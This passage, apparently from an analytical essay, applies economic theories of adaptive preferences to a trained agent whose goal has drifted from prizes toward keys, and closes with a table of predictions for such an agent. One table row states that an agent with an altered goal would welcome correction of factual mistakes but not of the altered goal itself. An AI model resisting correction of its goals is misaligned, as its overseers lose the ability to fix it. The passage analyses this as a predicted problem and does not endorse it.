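For example, suppose that living standards run from 0 to 10, each point is worth 1, and a person loses the square of the distance between what she has and what she is used to. If she is used to 0, she would refuse to jump straight to 10, because she would gain 10 and lose 100. But she would accept an increase of half a point, which gains her 0.5 and loses her 0.25. Once she is used to that, she would accept another half point, and twenty such steps take her to 10. From there, she would refuse any step down. In this sense 10 is better than 0, even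 though she would refuse to jump from either one to the other.

Such sequences might return to their starting point. Von Weizsäcker describes someone who ranks B above A above C when used to A, C above B above A when used to B, and A above C above B when used to C. Each pair fits the definition of adaptive preferences, yet she would move from A to B to C and back to A, and count every move as an improvement. He proves that this cannot happen if preferences are continuous, more of everything is always better, and some further regularity conditions hold. Under these assumptions, there is a fixed function that rises along every sequence of improvements and can serve as a utility function. In a later book, von Weizsäcker argues that economists' standard welfare calculations remain valid as long as preferences are adaptive.

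The continuity condition excludes choices among a few separate things, such as keys, chests and coins. He also has to assume that people prefer a series of improvements to staying put, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. This standard seems too permissive for a trained agent. Someone could lead it from wanting chests to wanting keys through steps it preferred at each point, and the result would count as an improvement.

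Other economists reject the search for settled preferences. Dold and Rizzo (2021), in *Old Chicago against Static Welfare Economics*, attribute to Frank Knight and James Buchanan the view that well-integrated preferences are an intellectual construct and cannot be the basis for judging welfare. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, discusses a related proposal to judge people's situations by their opportunities rather than by whether they get what they prefer. VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* notes that economists now have several precise methods for judging welfare when preferences change, but that these reach different conclusions.

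The designer of a system can judge it by an objective that does not change with the system's tastes. That objective can show that the agent with the two boxes has got worse at its job, however satisfied the agent is. Designers have to state the objective separately because they cannot infer it from the agent's choices. Engh proves that a platform can raise its users' welfare without estimating their utility, by showing them more of whatever they choose more often than they come across it.

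This advice can have bad results, as the ten boxes show. At λ = 0.3, the agent takes the key 56% of the time and the prize 29%, though each is in only one box in ten. If the designer changed the mix of boxes to match these choices, the agent would take the key 79% of the time and the prize 21%. It would be better off by its current values, but it would find fewer prizes. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the utility behind the choices is the one that matters.

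We can't infer the system's own welfare, if it has any, from the designers' objective. Removing the agent's liking for keys would gain the designers 0.3 per run, but whether it would benefit the agent depends on whether we judge by its tastes before or after the change. Anna's case raises the same problem, and the methods for solving it are disputed.

The table gives the verdict on each prediction for an agent whose goal has changed.

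| Prediction | Where fixed utility comes in | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rises with the stakes | The payoffs that make looking worthwhile | Holds only by the agent's current values | Derived from Csaba's formula |
| Cheaper information or more thought improves the choice | The same function chooses and scores | Holds only by the agent's current values | Derived from the logit rule; Marklund and colleagues prove a related result for flawed objectives |
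| Behaviour returns to the original optimum after a shock | The best action does not depend on the past | Fails, unless the attachment fades | Derived |
| More information never hurts | The agent picks the option with the highest score | Holds only by the agent's current values; may be false for whoever set the objective | *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* states it for a principal and an agent; derived for altered goals |
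| Familiar situations get little fresh reasoning | Only in the definition of the right answer | Holds, but fresh reasoning now serves the new goal | Derived from Ilut and Valchev's model |
| An agent shown its error welcomes correction | An error lowers the agent's own utility | Holds for mistakes of fact; fails for the altered goal itself | Derived |
| Satisfying preferences measures welfare | Preferences do not depend on what they measure | Disputed | von Weizsäcker defends it for adaptive preferences; Dold and Rizzo report Knight's and Buchanan's objections |
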